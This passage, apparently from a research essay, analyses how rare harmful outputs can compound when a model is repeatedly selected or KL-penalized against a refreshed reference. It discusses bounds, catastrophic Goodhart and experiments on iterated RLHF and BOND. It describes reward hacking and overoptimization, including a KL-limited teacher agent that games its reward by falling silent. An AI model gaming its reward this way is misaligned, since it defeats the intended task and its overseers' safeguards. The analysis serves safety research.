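| Exact selection | 1.76, 2.67, 3.37 | 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% |
| New centre, original spread | 1.76, 3.51, 5.26 | 0.14%, 11%, 70% |
| New centre, refitted spread | 1.76, 2.48, 2.77 | below one in a trillion throughout |
| New centre, spread measured from the old one | 1.76, 4.92, 10.62 | 4.8%, 52%, 84% |

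All four have the same average after round one, yet their harm rates differ by a factor of more than a billion. With the original spread, the harm rate grows about 1,350-fold in that round, although the quantilizer's cap is 10-fold. The total variation distance between this model and the exact quantilizer is about 0.51, because the model puts nearly a third of its outputs below the cutoff and too many far above it. The recursion still holds, but its bound is weak, allowing a harm rate of up to 51% after round one (own arithmetic).

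We can't tell from the training examples which procedure is right about the harm. A hundred selected outputs will almost never include one above 4.75, so the model's rate there depends on how it extends the pattern beyond its examples. The selected outputs crowd near the cutoff with a long tail above it, and a bell curve fitted to them loses that shape. Zhang and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a skewed curve that has the same average and spread but a longer tail towards better scores. For a process that keeps the top 35% each round, this change alone moved the stalling point from 2.28 to 4.12 standard deviations. A neural network doesn't fit a bell curve, but it also has to extend the pattern beyond its examples.

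Refitting the spread looks safe here only because the harm lies beyond the stalling point. If harm began at a score of 2.9, which π0 exceeds about once in 540 outputs, the same process would make practically every output harmful by round five (own arithmetic). People who design these search methods also regard stalling as a failure, and they usually prevent it by enlarging the spread after each fit. To keep moving while selecting the top tenth, a process has to multiply the variance by at least 5.9 in every round (own arithmetic, from the formula above), which also makes the harmful outputs reachable again.

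Researchers commonly assume that a higher score is always available when they model a search that is still far from its optimum, as Grahl, Minner and Rothlauf note in *An Analysis of Iterated Density Estimation and Sampling in the UMDAc Algorithm*. A developer who plans several rounds of improvement hopes to be in that situation.

Much of the spread survives selection in animal and plant breeding, because the reshuffling of genes creates new variation in every generation. Breeders practise truncation selection, which means using only the top-scoring fraction as parents. When the top tenth become parents, the average of their offspring moves by 1.755 standard deviations times the trait's heritability, the fraction of the variation that parents pass on. With a heritability of 0.3 and a constant spread, the average in the tenth generation is more than 4.75 standard deviations above the original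 average, a level that only one animal in a million initially reached (own arithmetic).

### The cross-entropy method

Repeated selection and refitting is an established technique called the cross-entropy method. Each round draws a sample, keeps the best part of it, typically 1% to 10%, and fits a new distribution to that part. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) traces the method to a 1997 algorithm by Reuven Rubinstein for estimating the probability of rare events.

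One of their examples is a guessing game with a hidden string of ten 0s and 1s, where a guess scores one point for each correct position. The method starts with fair coin flips, so each guess has one chance in 1,024 of matching the string. Each round draws 50 guesses, keeps the best five, and sets the probability of a 1 in each position to its frequency among those five. After three rounds it produces the hidden string every time.

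The first round alone raises the probability of the hidden string from 0.1% to 3.7%, a factor of 38. An exact quantilizer keeping the same top tenth could raise it by a factor of at most 10. The method exceeds that limit because it learns each position separately, so it can combine a correct digit from one good guess with a correct digit from another and produce a string better than any it has seen. Sampling luck doesn't explain the excess, since with unlimited guesses the probability would rise even further, to about 7% (own arithmetic). If the hidden string were a harmful output, its probability would exceed the quantilizer's bound in the same way.

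The version for rare events behaves differently. The tutorial's example estimates how often the shortest route between two points, connected by five links of random length, is longer than 2. Direct simulation with 100 million draws gave about 1.3 in 100,000. The cross-entropy method drew 1,000 samples per round and refitted to the top tenth. After four refits, at least a tenth of its draws had a shortest route longer than 2. Four rounds of exact selection at q = 0.1 would have given about 13% (own arithmetic), so the learned process stayed close to the exact one.

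This version weights each kept draw by the ratio of its probability under the original distribution to its probability under the current one. With enough samples, every refit then targets the original distribution's own top slice, regardless of the earlier rounds' results. Later rounds therefore don't compound early errors, although the latest fit can still be wrong. The final estimate was 1.34 in 100,000 and took roughly a two-thousandth of the computing time.

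de Boer and colleagues drop the weights when they use the method for optimization, as in the guessing game. Their reason is that the starting distribution there is arbitrary, which makes a correction back to it meaningless. That reason doesn't apply to a developer who starts from π0 because somebody checked it.

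## Does a KL penalty against the previous policy compound in the same way?

A KL penalty against the previous policy compounds in the same way if the scores lie within a fixed range. Each round can then raise an output's probability by at most some factor, and these factors multiply from round to round, as they do for a quantilizer. If the scores have no upper limit, there is no such maximum factor, and a single round can make a rare harm far more common. A small KL divergence doesn't show that rare harms have stayed rare in either case.

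### One round, then many

The policy that maximizes average score − β · KL(π‖b) has an exact formula. With s(y) for the score of an output, it is

π*(y) = b(y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(s/β) under the base and makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, substitute the formula into the objective. For any policy π, the objective becomes

β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

Only the second term depends on π, and it vanishes when π equals π*. Zhang (2026) calls this solution classical in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes it as an exponential tilt of the base by the reward. The tilt leaves every output with some probability, whereas a quantilizer gives zero probability to outputs below its cutoff.

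The normalizer Z is at least exp(lowest score/β), so no output becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely, where R is the highest score minus the lowest. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.434, that factor is 10, the same as for a 0.1-quantilizer. Z is also at least exp(the base's average score/β), which often gives a tighter cap. If the average is 0.5 in this example, the top-scoring output becomes at most 3.2 times as likely (own arithmetic).

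When the next round takes π* as its base, it multiplies by another exponential. After T rounds at the same β,

πT(y) is proportional to π0(y) · exp((s1(y) + s2(y) + … + sT(y))/β),

and the worst-case factor relative to π0 is at most exp(TR/β). For the running example, with scores between 0 and 1, the bound lasts this long (own arithmetic):

| Penalty strength β | Largest ratio in one round | Rounds until the bound on the harm rate reaches 1 |
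|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2 |
| 0.434 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 14 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 139 |

If the score stays the same, T rounds at strength β give the same policy as one round against π0 at strength β/T. For example, ten rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, where the penalty is a tenth as strong.

Unlike quantilization, a KL penalty also lets a later round undo an earlier one, because the exponents can cancel. Suppose one round rewards long answers and the next rewards short ones equally strongly. The two scores add up to a constant, so the second round restores π0 exactly. By contrast, the two quantilizers in the earlier length example left a narrow band of answers, each 100 times as likely as before. The true worst-case factor under the KL penalty therefore depends on the range of the summed scores, which is at most TR.

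The harm rate can come close to the limit. If the harmful output scores 1 and everything else scores 0, each round at β = 0.434 multiplies the odds of harm by 10. Six rounds raise the odds from 1:1,000,000 to 1:1, so π6 produces the harmful output half the time (own arithmetic).

The number of rounds can be large in practice. Many developers keep the starting model as the reference throughout training, but Zhang's method has no separate reference model. It penalizes the model for moving away from the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that generated its training data, so each new checkpoint becomes a new base. The method is designed for training AI agents, whose tasks take minutes, so workers often generate data with a checkpoint that training has already moved past. The penalty is meant to keep updates sound when the data are stale, and it doesn't limit the distance from π0. Real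 updates also move only part of the way to each optimum, and they include the learning errors described earlier.

Zhang's main version applies the penalty to each token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces in one step. At least for plain text, the caps on the tokens don't multiply along the answer, whereas they do multiply when a system quantilizes every action separately. Each token's score is its advantage, which is how much choosing it raises the expected final reward. The advantages along an answer add up to the final reward minus the average reward for that prompt, and the normalizing terms can only lower the total. The whole answer therefore becomes at most exp(R/β) times as likely, where R is the range of the final reward (own arithmetic from Zhang's formulas).

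### Scores without an upper limit

In the earlier bell-curve example, where harm begins at a score of 4.75, each KL-penalized round moves the curve up by 1/β and leaves its spread unchanged. With β = 1, the harm rate after rounds one to five is 0.009%, 0.3%, 4%, 23% and 60%. The first round raises the rate 87-fold, at a KL divergence of only 0.5 nats. The penalty does not cap how many times more likely an output can become, and this ratio grows with the score. An output that scores 10 becomes about 13,000 times as likely in one round (own arithmetic).

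Other distributions of scores behave much worse. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a learned reward as the sum of an output's true value and an error, and ask whether a KL penalty can contain the error. The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of it exceeding a level x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x, as with financial returns. With a heavy-tailed score, Z is infinite for every β, so the formula for the optimum no longer applies and every policy can be improved on.

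Their first theorem shows that, for a heavy-tailed score, a policy can reach any average score, however high, with a KL divergence from the base as close to zero as desired. The construction gives a total probability of c/t to the outputs that score above t, and keeps all other outputs in their old proportions. As t grows, the KL divergence goes to zero, while the average score still rises by about c or more. For example, suppose the base scores above x with probability 1/x³, for x of 1 or more, which makes its average 1.5. A policy that draws an output scoring above a million once in 100,000 draws has an average of 16.5, and its KL divergence from the base is 0.0003 nats (own arithmetic).

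If the error produced those extreme scores, the outputs' true value is no better than the base's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem is about the lost benefit, not about whether the extreme outputs also do harm. But π0 almost never produced these outputs, so probably nobody has checked them.

With light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in score. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the optimum's true value grows without limit as β falls. Kwa and colleagues found the same difference between light and heavy tails when they replaced the penalty with selection above a score threshold, under slightly stronger assumptions. As the threshold rises, the true value grows if the errors are light-tailed and returns to the base's average if they are heavy-tailed. A quantilizer that uses the same score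 for many rounds selects above an ever higher threshold, so this result applies to it too.

Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of two open reward models, using random strings and answers written by a chat model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one sample was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. The assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of true quality also seems to fail in practice. Earlier experiments had found that true quality eventually falls as training pushes a reward model's score up, even though the rewards looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that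 outputs with large errors also tend to be bad ones.

A limit on each output's reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure and restores the factor exp(TR/β). If a developer squashes only the average reward into a fixed range, the policy can still reach the top of the range with a few extreme outputs and almost no KL divergence. A limit can also misstate the goal. For example, clipping the rewards of an agent that trades shares removes its reason to care about very large losses.

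### What a KL limit says about one rare harm

Developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. This fixes the target instead of β, so exp(R/β) can take any value. A KL limit still has some use. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, use the fact that the optimum lies within Δr/β nats of its reference, where Δr is the gain in average reward. If it were further away, the penalty would exceed the gain, and staying at the reference would be better. They conclude that a round of preference training can change how a model retrieves its knowledge while roughly preserving what it has stored. A similar argument about rare harms fails.

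Let p be the probability of harm under the base and p′ its probability under the new policy. Sorting all outputs into two groups, harmful and harmless, can't increase the KL divergence, so

p′ · ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) · ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(π‖b).

No better bound exists in terms of KL alone, because some policy always reaches it. That policy raises the total probability of harm to p′ and scales everything else down evenly. It is also the optimum when the score is 1 for the harm and 0 for everything else. For a harm with p of one in a million, the limits are these (own arithmetic):

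| KL divergence from the base | Largest possible harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 0.023% |
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% |
| 2.3 nats | 20% |

The 0.1-quantilizer also has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, but its cap keeps the harm rate at or below 0.001%. To guarantee the same tenfold limit by limiting KL alone, a developer would have to keep the divergence below 0.000014 nats (own arithmetic).

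A huge ratio adds little to the KL because KL counts only its logarithm, averaged over the new policy's outputs. If a one-in-a-million harm becomes 95,000 times as likely, each harmful output contributes 11.5 nats, but only 9.5% of the outputs are harmful, so the average is about 1 nat. For the same reason, a harm being rarer under π0 gives little extra protection. With a limit of 1 nat, a harm that π0 does once in a billion outputs can still rise to 5.9% (own arithmetic).

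### Five small rounds

The limits compound badly when the base moves. Suppose each round stays within 0.1 nats of the round before, and the harm grows as much as that allows (own arithmetic):

| Round | Largest harm rate | KL from the previous policy | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 8.7% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 44% | 0.1 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.1 | 8.5 |

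The five steps add up to 0.5 nats, but π5 is 8.5 nats from π0. A single round with a limit of 0.5 nats from π0 would have allowed a harm rate of at most 5.1%.

This is an ordinary KL-penalized process if the score is 1 for the harm and 0 for everything else, and the developer resets β each round to hit the target. The required β rises from 0.11 in round one to 1.1 in round five, so the developer would see the penalty get stronger every round (own arithmetic).

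Distances on a map obey the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour. KL divergence does not. For two rounds,

KL(π2‖π0) = KL(π2‖π1) + the average of ln(π1/π0) under π2.

The last average is taken under π2, which produces more of the outputs that round one had already made likelier. It is therefore higher than KL(π1‖π0), which is the same average taken under π1, so the total divergence from π0 is more than the sum of the two steps' divergences.

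*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case. A trusted policy never takes a certain action, a base policy that imitates it takes the action with a tiny probability, and a new policy is identical to the base. The KL divergence from the base is zero for the new policy and tiny for the trusted policy, yet the new policy's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite.

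### Measures that do better

The largest log-ratio (the logarithm of the largest probability ratio over all outputs) adds up across rounds, as bits of selection do. If it is R/β in each round, the total after T rounds is TR/β.

The same quantity is central to differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics without exposing the people in the data. In its strict form, it caps how much one person's record can change the log-probability of any result. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, notes that for a family whose records are all in the data, the cap on their combined effect grows in proportion to the number of members. Each family member adds one step, as each round does here.

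Mironov studied a family of divergences that runs from KL to the largest log-ratio. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

Dα(π‖b) = ln(average of (π/b)^α under b) / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it becomes the largest log-ratio. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios. An inequality that Mironov reproduces turns this into a bound on any event:

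π(event) ≤ (exp(Dα) · b(event))^((α − 1)/α).

At a divergence of 2.3 nats, the bounds on a one-in-a-million harm differ widely (own arithmetic):

| Order of the divergence | Bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 20% |
| 2 | 0.32% |
| 10 | 0.0032% |
| Infinite (largest log-ratio) | 0.001% |

For any finite order, the bound is still weaker for rarer events. In Mironov's example, with order 10 and a divergence of 0.1, the bound allows a probability of 0.5 to rise to 0.586, a factor of 1.17, and a probability of one in a million to rise to 4.36 in a million.

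Rényi divergences obey only a weak triangle inequality, so combining the bounds from two steps gives a bound at a lower order. In the simplest version, every doubling of the number of steps halves the order and triples the divergence. Suppose each round has an order-16 divergence of at most 0.1 from the one before. The developer can then guarantee a divergence of at most 0.3 at order 8 after two rounds, 0.9 at order 4 after four rounds, and 2.7 at order 2 after eight rounds. The bound on the harm rate rises from 2.6 in a million after one round to 7.3 after two, 62 after four, and about 3,900 after eight. The rule gives no bound for sixteen rounds, because it needs an order above 1 and the order would have fallen to 1 (own arithmetic). By comparison, eight rounds that each keep the largest log-ratio below 0.1 raise the harm by a factor of at most 2.2.

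The developer can combine the two kinds of limit without reducing the Rényi order, by adding the last round's Rényi divergence to a total cap on the largest log-ratio over the earlier rounds.

The divergence of order 2 is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, the average probability ratio under the new policy minus one. An output that becomes 1,000 times as likely adds 6.9 to the average in the KL divergence and 999 to the average in chi-squared (own arithmetic). Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared to protect the true reward when a system trains on a substitute. They assume that the two rewards have a positive correlation r on the behaviour of a base policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base, they prove that

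true gain ≥ (substitute gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

For example, if r = 0.8, the chi-squared divergence is 0.25 and the proxy reward rises by 0.5, then the true reward rises by at least 0.25 (own arithmetic).

The chi-squared divergence in this theorem, like Kosoy's ratio, compares how often the policies visit each state, and it also compares how often they take each action there. In a simulated insulin-dosing task, training on a substitute reward that favoured low costs lowered the true reward from −72,600 to −599,000. With a KL penalty on the actions alone, the true reward was −73,400, slightly below the base policy's, and with a chi-squared penalty on visits it was −47,600. For a language model trained on human preferences, comparing policies by their actions is equivalent to comparing them by their visits, and the choice of divergence mattered much less. The true reward was 16.37 for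 the base policy, 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

Kwa and colleagues objected to an earlier version of this work, which penalized differences in visits, because KL has the same weakness when it measures visits. The 2025 revision partly answers them by recommending chi-squared divergence instead, which blocks their construction if the score has finite variance. The average score can then rise by at most the score's standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The policy in the heavy-tailed example above has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million (own arithmetic).

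A chi-squared penalty doesn't solve the problem of a moving base. For small changes, chi-squared is about twice the KL divergence, so a limit of 0.2 is comparable to the 0.1 nats used above. Over five rounds at that limit, the probability of the one-in-a-million harm can rise to 0.045%, 1%, 5.4%, 16% and then 32% (own arithmetic). The theorem also requires the correlation to hold under the base, so the developer has to establish it again for every new base. Training on the substitute tends to destroy that correlation. It broke down in all the environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested once a system optimized the substitute without a penalty.

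### When the fixed base is only an imitation

Keeping the base fixed removes the compounding, but Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL limit can still fail if the base is a model that has learned to imitate trusted people. Training the imitator keeps the people's KL divergence from the model small, and the limit keeps the new policy's divergence from the model small. Safety depends on the new policy's divergence from the people, which can still be large because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

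Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. For any explanation of how people behave, there is a copy that agrees with it until some unprecedented event, then switches to a plan that earns nearly the highest possible reward. Both fit all the data so far equally well. The copy's program is longer only by the description of the event, the reward and a search for the plan, plus a term for the target reward. The imitator must therefore give the copy at least a certain minimum probability.

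A policy under a KL limit can wait for the event and then follow the plan. The switch adds to the KL divergence once, by an amount set by that extra program length, and continuing the plan adds almost nothing, however long it goes on. More training data barely raises that amount, since there is nearly always some simple event that has not happened yet. The people being imitated might never have behaved this way.

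A small version of the switch appeared in an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The trained agent played a teacher and received more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded, as judged by a second model. Mixtral served as both the student and the fixed base model, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the judging model rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each time. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the base model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

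A KL divergence of ten nats allows a permanent switch to anything that the base does once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher kept silent in this way in even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind Mixtral's training data. If they are right, the agent was further from the human data than from the model. They also advise developers to count the total KL divergence over a conversation. Even a limit of 0.1 nats per token allows 25.6 nats over 256 tokens (own arithmetic).

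The experiment doesn't confirm the theory's claim that near-optimal plans tend to be simple. Silence was a simple behaviour and probably the best available for this reward, but one example with one reward can't establish a general tendency. The ideal imitator is also far from any real language model, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a model's harm rate in familiar conversations may be a poor guide to its rate in new situations, and any bound relative to π0 would multiply the rate in new situations.

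A cap on ratios would have contained the switch to silence better than the KL budget did. If the base falls silent in one conversation in 22,026, a 0.1-quantilizer over whole conversations falls silent in at most about one in 2,200. A chi-squared penalty would also penalize the switch heavily, since a complete switch has a divergence of about 22,000 (own arithmetic). Total variation distance is a worse choice than KL, which at least gives no probability to actions the base never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed reward, even if the base copies the trusted people perfectly.

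Cohen and colleagues propose using a different base, a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remainder. If the set includes the true description of the trusted people, the imitator never makes an action more likely than they do, so any KL limit relative to it also holds relative to them. The system asks for help less and less over time, though it may refuse to act when its explanations disagree. In the 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute such an imitator. They thought a collection of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but were reluctant to rely on it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant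 explanation.

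## What have experiments with refreshed reference models found?

When the reference model is refreshed, scores often keep rising for several rounds, but the policy drifts far from π0 and a bad round is hard to undo later. The one study below that directly compared starting points got its most reliable results by restarting every round from π0. None of the experiments tested for rare, severe harms.

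### Four rounds from three starting points

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes pairs of answers, people pick the better one of each pair, and a reward model learns to predict their picks. The language model then trains to earn a high reward under a KL penalty. Iterated RLHF repeats this cycle with new preferences about the latest model's answers. This is meant to reduce overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. Overoptimization happens partly because training leads the model to write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

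Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this cycle on prompts from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating RLHF. They first fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter policy on example answers, and this fine-tuned model serves as π0. A 7-billion-parameter model was used in place of human judges to label which answers were better, and its "gold" score was the measure of true quality. The reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters. In each round, the researchers collected preferences on 1,000 prompts and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every setup with eight random seeds.

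They compared three ways to start a round:

- **Last policy.** The round continues from the previous round's output.
- **Interpolation.** The round starts from a model whose weights (its internal parameters) lie between those of the previous round's starting point and those of its output.
- **Original.** The round starts again from π0, so earlier rounds influence it only through the preference data and the reward model.

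The KL penalty applies to the distance from the round's starting point, so the first two options also refresh the base.

By round four, the last-policy and interpolated runs started much further from π0 than the restarted runs, which begin each round at π0. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to KL compounding, since each round begins further from π0 than the one before. The five-round example in the previous section showed that the total KL can exceed the sum of the KL from each step.

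The runs that continued from the last policy did worst. They overoptimized in round two, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three or four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the long training, which had reduced the variety of the model's answers. Runs that combined preference data in the same way but restarted from π0 improved in every round.

Interpolation improved steadily on average but remained worse than restarting, and seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover. The best results came from restarting at π0 and training the reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far. In round one, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from π0. By round four, the restarted runs kept a positive gold score at those distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization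 remained in every setup.

Interpolation did much better with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a larger reward model gives better training signals and that policies overoptimize less against it, so interpolation starts from a safer policy. They expect interpolation might match or beat restarting after more rounds, but they did not test this.

These results are better evidence about starting weights than about the KL penalty. The penalty strength β was 0.0001, so a policy 50 nats from its reference lost 0.005 in reward, and one 200 nats away lost 0.02 (own arithmetic). Such a weak penalty probably restrained the policy very little, whichever reference it used. The experiment also changed the starting weights and the reference together, so it can't separate their effects.

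Average scores can miss problems among the highest-scoring answers, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of reward model scores and gold scores on 2,000 held-out prompts. In each round, the mismatch between the distributions shrank at first and then grew at high KL, with the fastest growth in round one. The mismatch grew at high KL even in the best setup, where the two average scores became close in later rounds.

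The researchers also considered whether the cycle of retraining the reward model and the policy must converge. A reward model is stable if retraining it on the answers of the policy it produced gives the same reward model back. A theorem about such feedback loops guarantees convergence to a stable model only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in rewards can greatly change the best policy.

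### A moving anchor against one large step

Google DeepMind's iterative version of *BOND* trains the policy on the best of n answers from an "anchor" model, which starts as π0. After a set number of steps, the current policy becomes the new anchor. Many rounds with a small n can therefore replace one round with a large N.

The DeepMind researchers avoided a single round of best-of-N with a large N because it eventually overoptimizes the reward, needs N samples for each example to imitate, and magnifies errors in ranking. For rare answers, the probability under best-of-N is proportional to the answer's rank (the share of the base's answers that score no higher) raised to the power N − 1. A 1% error in the rank becomes a 16% error in the probability at N = 16 and a factor of about 26,000 at N = 1,024. If each round's imitation is perfect, ten rounds of best-of-2 also reach N = 1,024, but a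 1% error in each round compounds to only about 10% (own arithmetic).

Researchers compared iterative and one-shot runs on a summarization task. The iterative runs used n = 2 or n = 4 and replaced the anchor every 1,000 steps, while the one-shot runs used N = 4, 8 or 16 against a fixed π0. The one-shot runs levelled off, sooner for smaller N. The iterative runs kept improving, faster with n = 4 than with n = 2. Both kinds of run showed essentially the same trade-off between the answers' ranks and the KL divergence from π0.

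So the moving anchor did not give a better score at a given distance from π0. It made training more efficient and stable, but it also removed the fixed limit on how far the policy could move from π0. With perfect imitation, the worst-case factor can never exceed 16 in the one-shot runs, whereas its cap in the n = 2 run passes 16 in the fifth round and reaches a million after 20,000 steps. In the n = 4 run, the cap reaches a million after 10,000 steps (own arithmetic).

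DeepMind's practical version, J-BOND, uses n = 2 and moves the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way towards the policy's at every step. DeepMind compared this with replacing the anchor every 50 steps, using Gemma 7B, an open Google model. Both runs reached the same reward, but the gradual anchor ended at a clearly lower KL from π0. Adding a penalty for moving away from the anchor also slowed the drift and improved the trade-off between reward and KL.

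J-BOND also earned more reward at a given KL than standard RLHF with a fixed reference, which the researchers ran at four penalty strengths. J-BOND's reward rose throughout training, and its KL from π0 grew linearly. The researchers see not having to choose a penalty strength in advance as an advantage, but, as with the total N, leaving it unchosen means there is no set limit on the distance from π0.

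These curves use the same reward model for training and measurement, so they can't show overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues could detect it because they had a separate judge. This difference in measurement may explain much of the contrast between BOND's steady gains and the failure of the last-policy runs. DeepMind also tested J-BOND in other ways, including on academic benchmarks, and used it to train released models such as Gemma 1.1.

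### Where the iteration ends

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) showed in *Faster WIND* that repeated best-of-n converges to π0 restricted to its highest-scoring outputs for each prompt, in their original proportions. The proof uses the equivalence between many rounds and one round with a very large n. Any output without the top score has a positive probability of losing to each competitor drawn, so its chance of winning goes to zero as n grows.

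The worst-case factor therefore stops growing at 1/p, where p is the probability that π0 gives to the top-scoring outputs. If the score is fine-grained enough to put a single output at the top, the process ends up always choosing that output. Yang and colleagues ran a small simulation of this kind with 20 prompts, each with 100 equally likely answers scored at random. In the limit, the probability of the best answer rises from 1% to 100% (own arithmetic).

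A pass-or-fail score gives a very different limit. If π0 passes a test in 10% of its attempts, no number of exact rounds can make any output more than 10 times as likely. If π0 produces a harmful output once in a million attempts, and that output passes the test, its frequency levels off at one in 100,000. But if π0 passes only once in 100,000 attempts, the same output can reach one attempt in ten (own arithmetic). The protection is weakest on the hardest problems, where developers have the most to gain from selection.

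Yang and colleagues also studied a version that mixes π0 back in every round. For each output, it raises the probabilities under the best-of-n policy, the current policy and π0 to chosen powers, multiplies them, and rescales the products to sum to 1. This process converges to the equilibrium of a game between two policies. Each policy's payoff is the average logarithm of the chance that its answer matches or beats the other's, minus β times its KL divergence from π0. The penalty is therefore measured from the original model however many rounds are run.

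Whether the mixture caps the worst-case factor depends on the weights. Suppose that each round gives weight w to best-of-2 from the current policy and weight 1 − w to π0, and that no single output has positive probability. Every policy in the sequence is then equivalent to a best-of-m from π0, where each round changes m to 2wm + 1 − w. The worst-case factor is m itself (own arithmetic, from Yang and colleagues' update rule):

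| Weight on π0 in each round | What happens to the worst-case factor |
|---|---|
| 67% | Settles at 2 |
| 60% | Settles at 3 |
| 55% | Settles at 5.5 |
| 50% | Grows by 0.5 in every round |
| 10% | Grows about 1.8-fold in every round and passes a million after 24 |
| 0% | Doubles in every round and passes a million after 20 |

Giving π0 a small weight only delays the growth by a few rounds. Stopping the growth requires giving π0 more than half the weight.

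Yang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds with each of three methods and tested it on four benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, a variant of J-BOND scored 7.86, 7.85 and 7.78 in successive rounds. A self-play method called SPPO scored 8.03, 7.94 and 7.91. Their own method, which has a term for staying close to π0, scored 7.99, 8.06 and 8.20. These scores fit the idea that keeping the model close to π0 helps in later rounds, but the differences are small, the results have no error bars, and the methods differ in other ways.

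### Why developers move the reference anyway

A fixed reference can hold a policy back when π0 almost never produces good answers. Suppose a good answer scores 1, everything else scores 0, and β = 0.1. One round of KL-penalized training multiplies the odds of the good answer by e^10, or about 22,000. If π0 gives that answer once in a million attempts, the trained policy gives it 2.2% of the time. More training against π0 doesn't help, because 2.2% is the optimum under that penalty. If the developer makes the trained policy the new reference and trains again, the rate rises to 99.8% (own arithmetic).

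As the previous section showed, two rounds at β = 0.1 with the same score give the same policy as one round against π0 at β = 0.05. In exact theory, refreshing the reference therefore achieves nothing here that weakening the penalty wouldn't. A harmful answer that scores 1 becomes more common by the same factor as a good answer with that score.

In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimization (DPO) on models that answer questions about images. Without a separate reward model, DPO raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, both relative to a reference model. They trained in three stages, on 5,000 easy pairs, 9,000 medium ones and 7,000 hard ones. They argue that with a fixed reference, the hard pairs can cause large KL penalties or leave almost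 no training signal. They therefore used each stage's output as the reference for the next stage, which resets the penalty to zero.

They also show that the final policy approximately follows the previous section's formula for repeated KL penalties, so the bound relative to π0 loosens as rewards accumulate over the stages. Their method reduced hallucinations, meaning statements that contradict the image, by up to 62.9%. That figure reflects the new data and a new training objective as well as the moving reference.

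In the longest-running example, *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model through eight successive runs on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks whose answers a program could check. They kept a small KL penalty, with the same β of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, because without one the variety of the model's answers quickly collapsed. As training went on, however, the penalty could dominate the objective, and the model's updates shrank.

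Their remedy was a "hard reset", which replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and restarted the optimizer, the procedure that turns training signals into weight changes. They did this when scores on a validation set fell or stopped improving, or when the KL from the reference spiked. When they extended the first run without a reset, its score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply, but when they reset and continued with the same settings, the validation scores kept improving. By the end, the model had gained 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning to put the answer in the required format.

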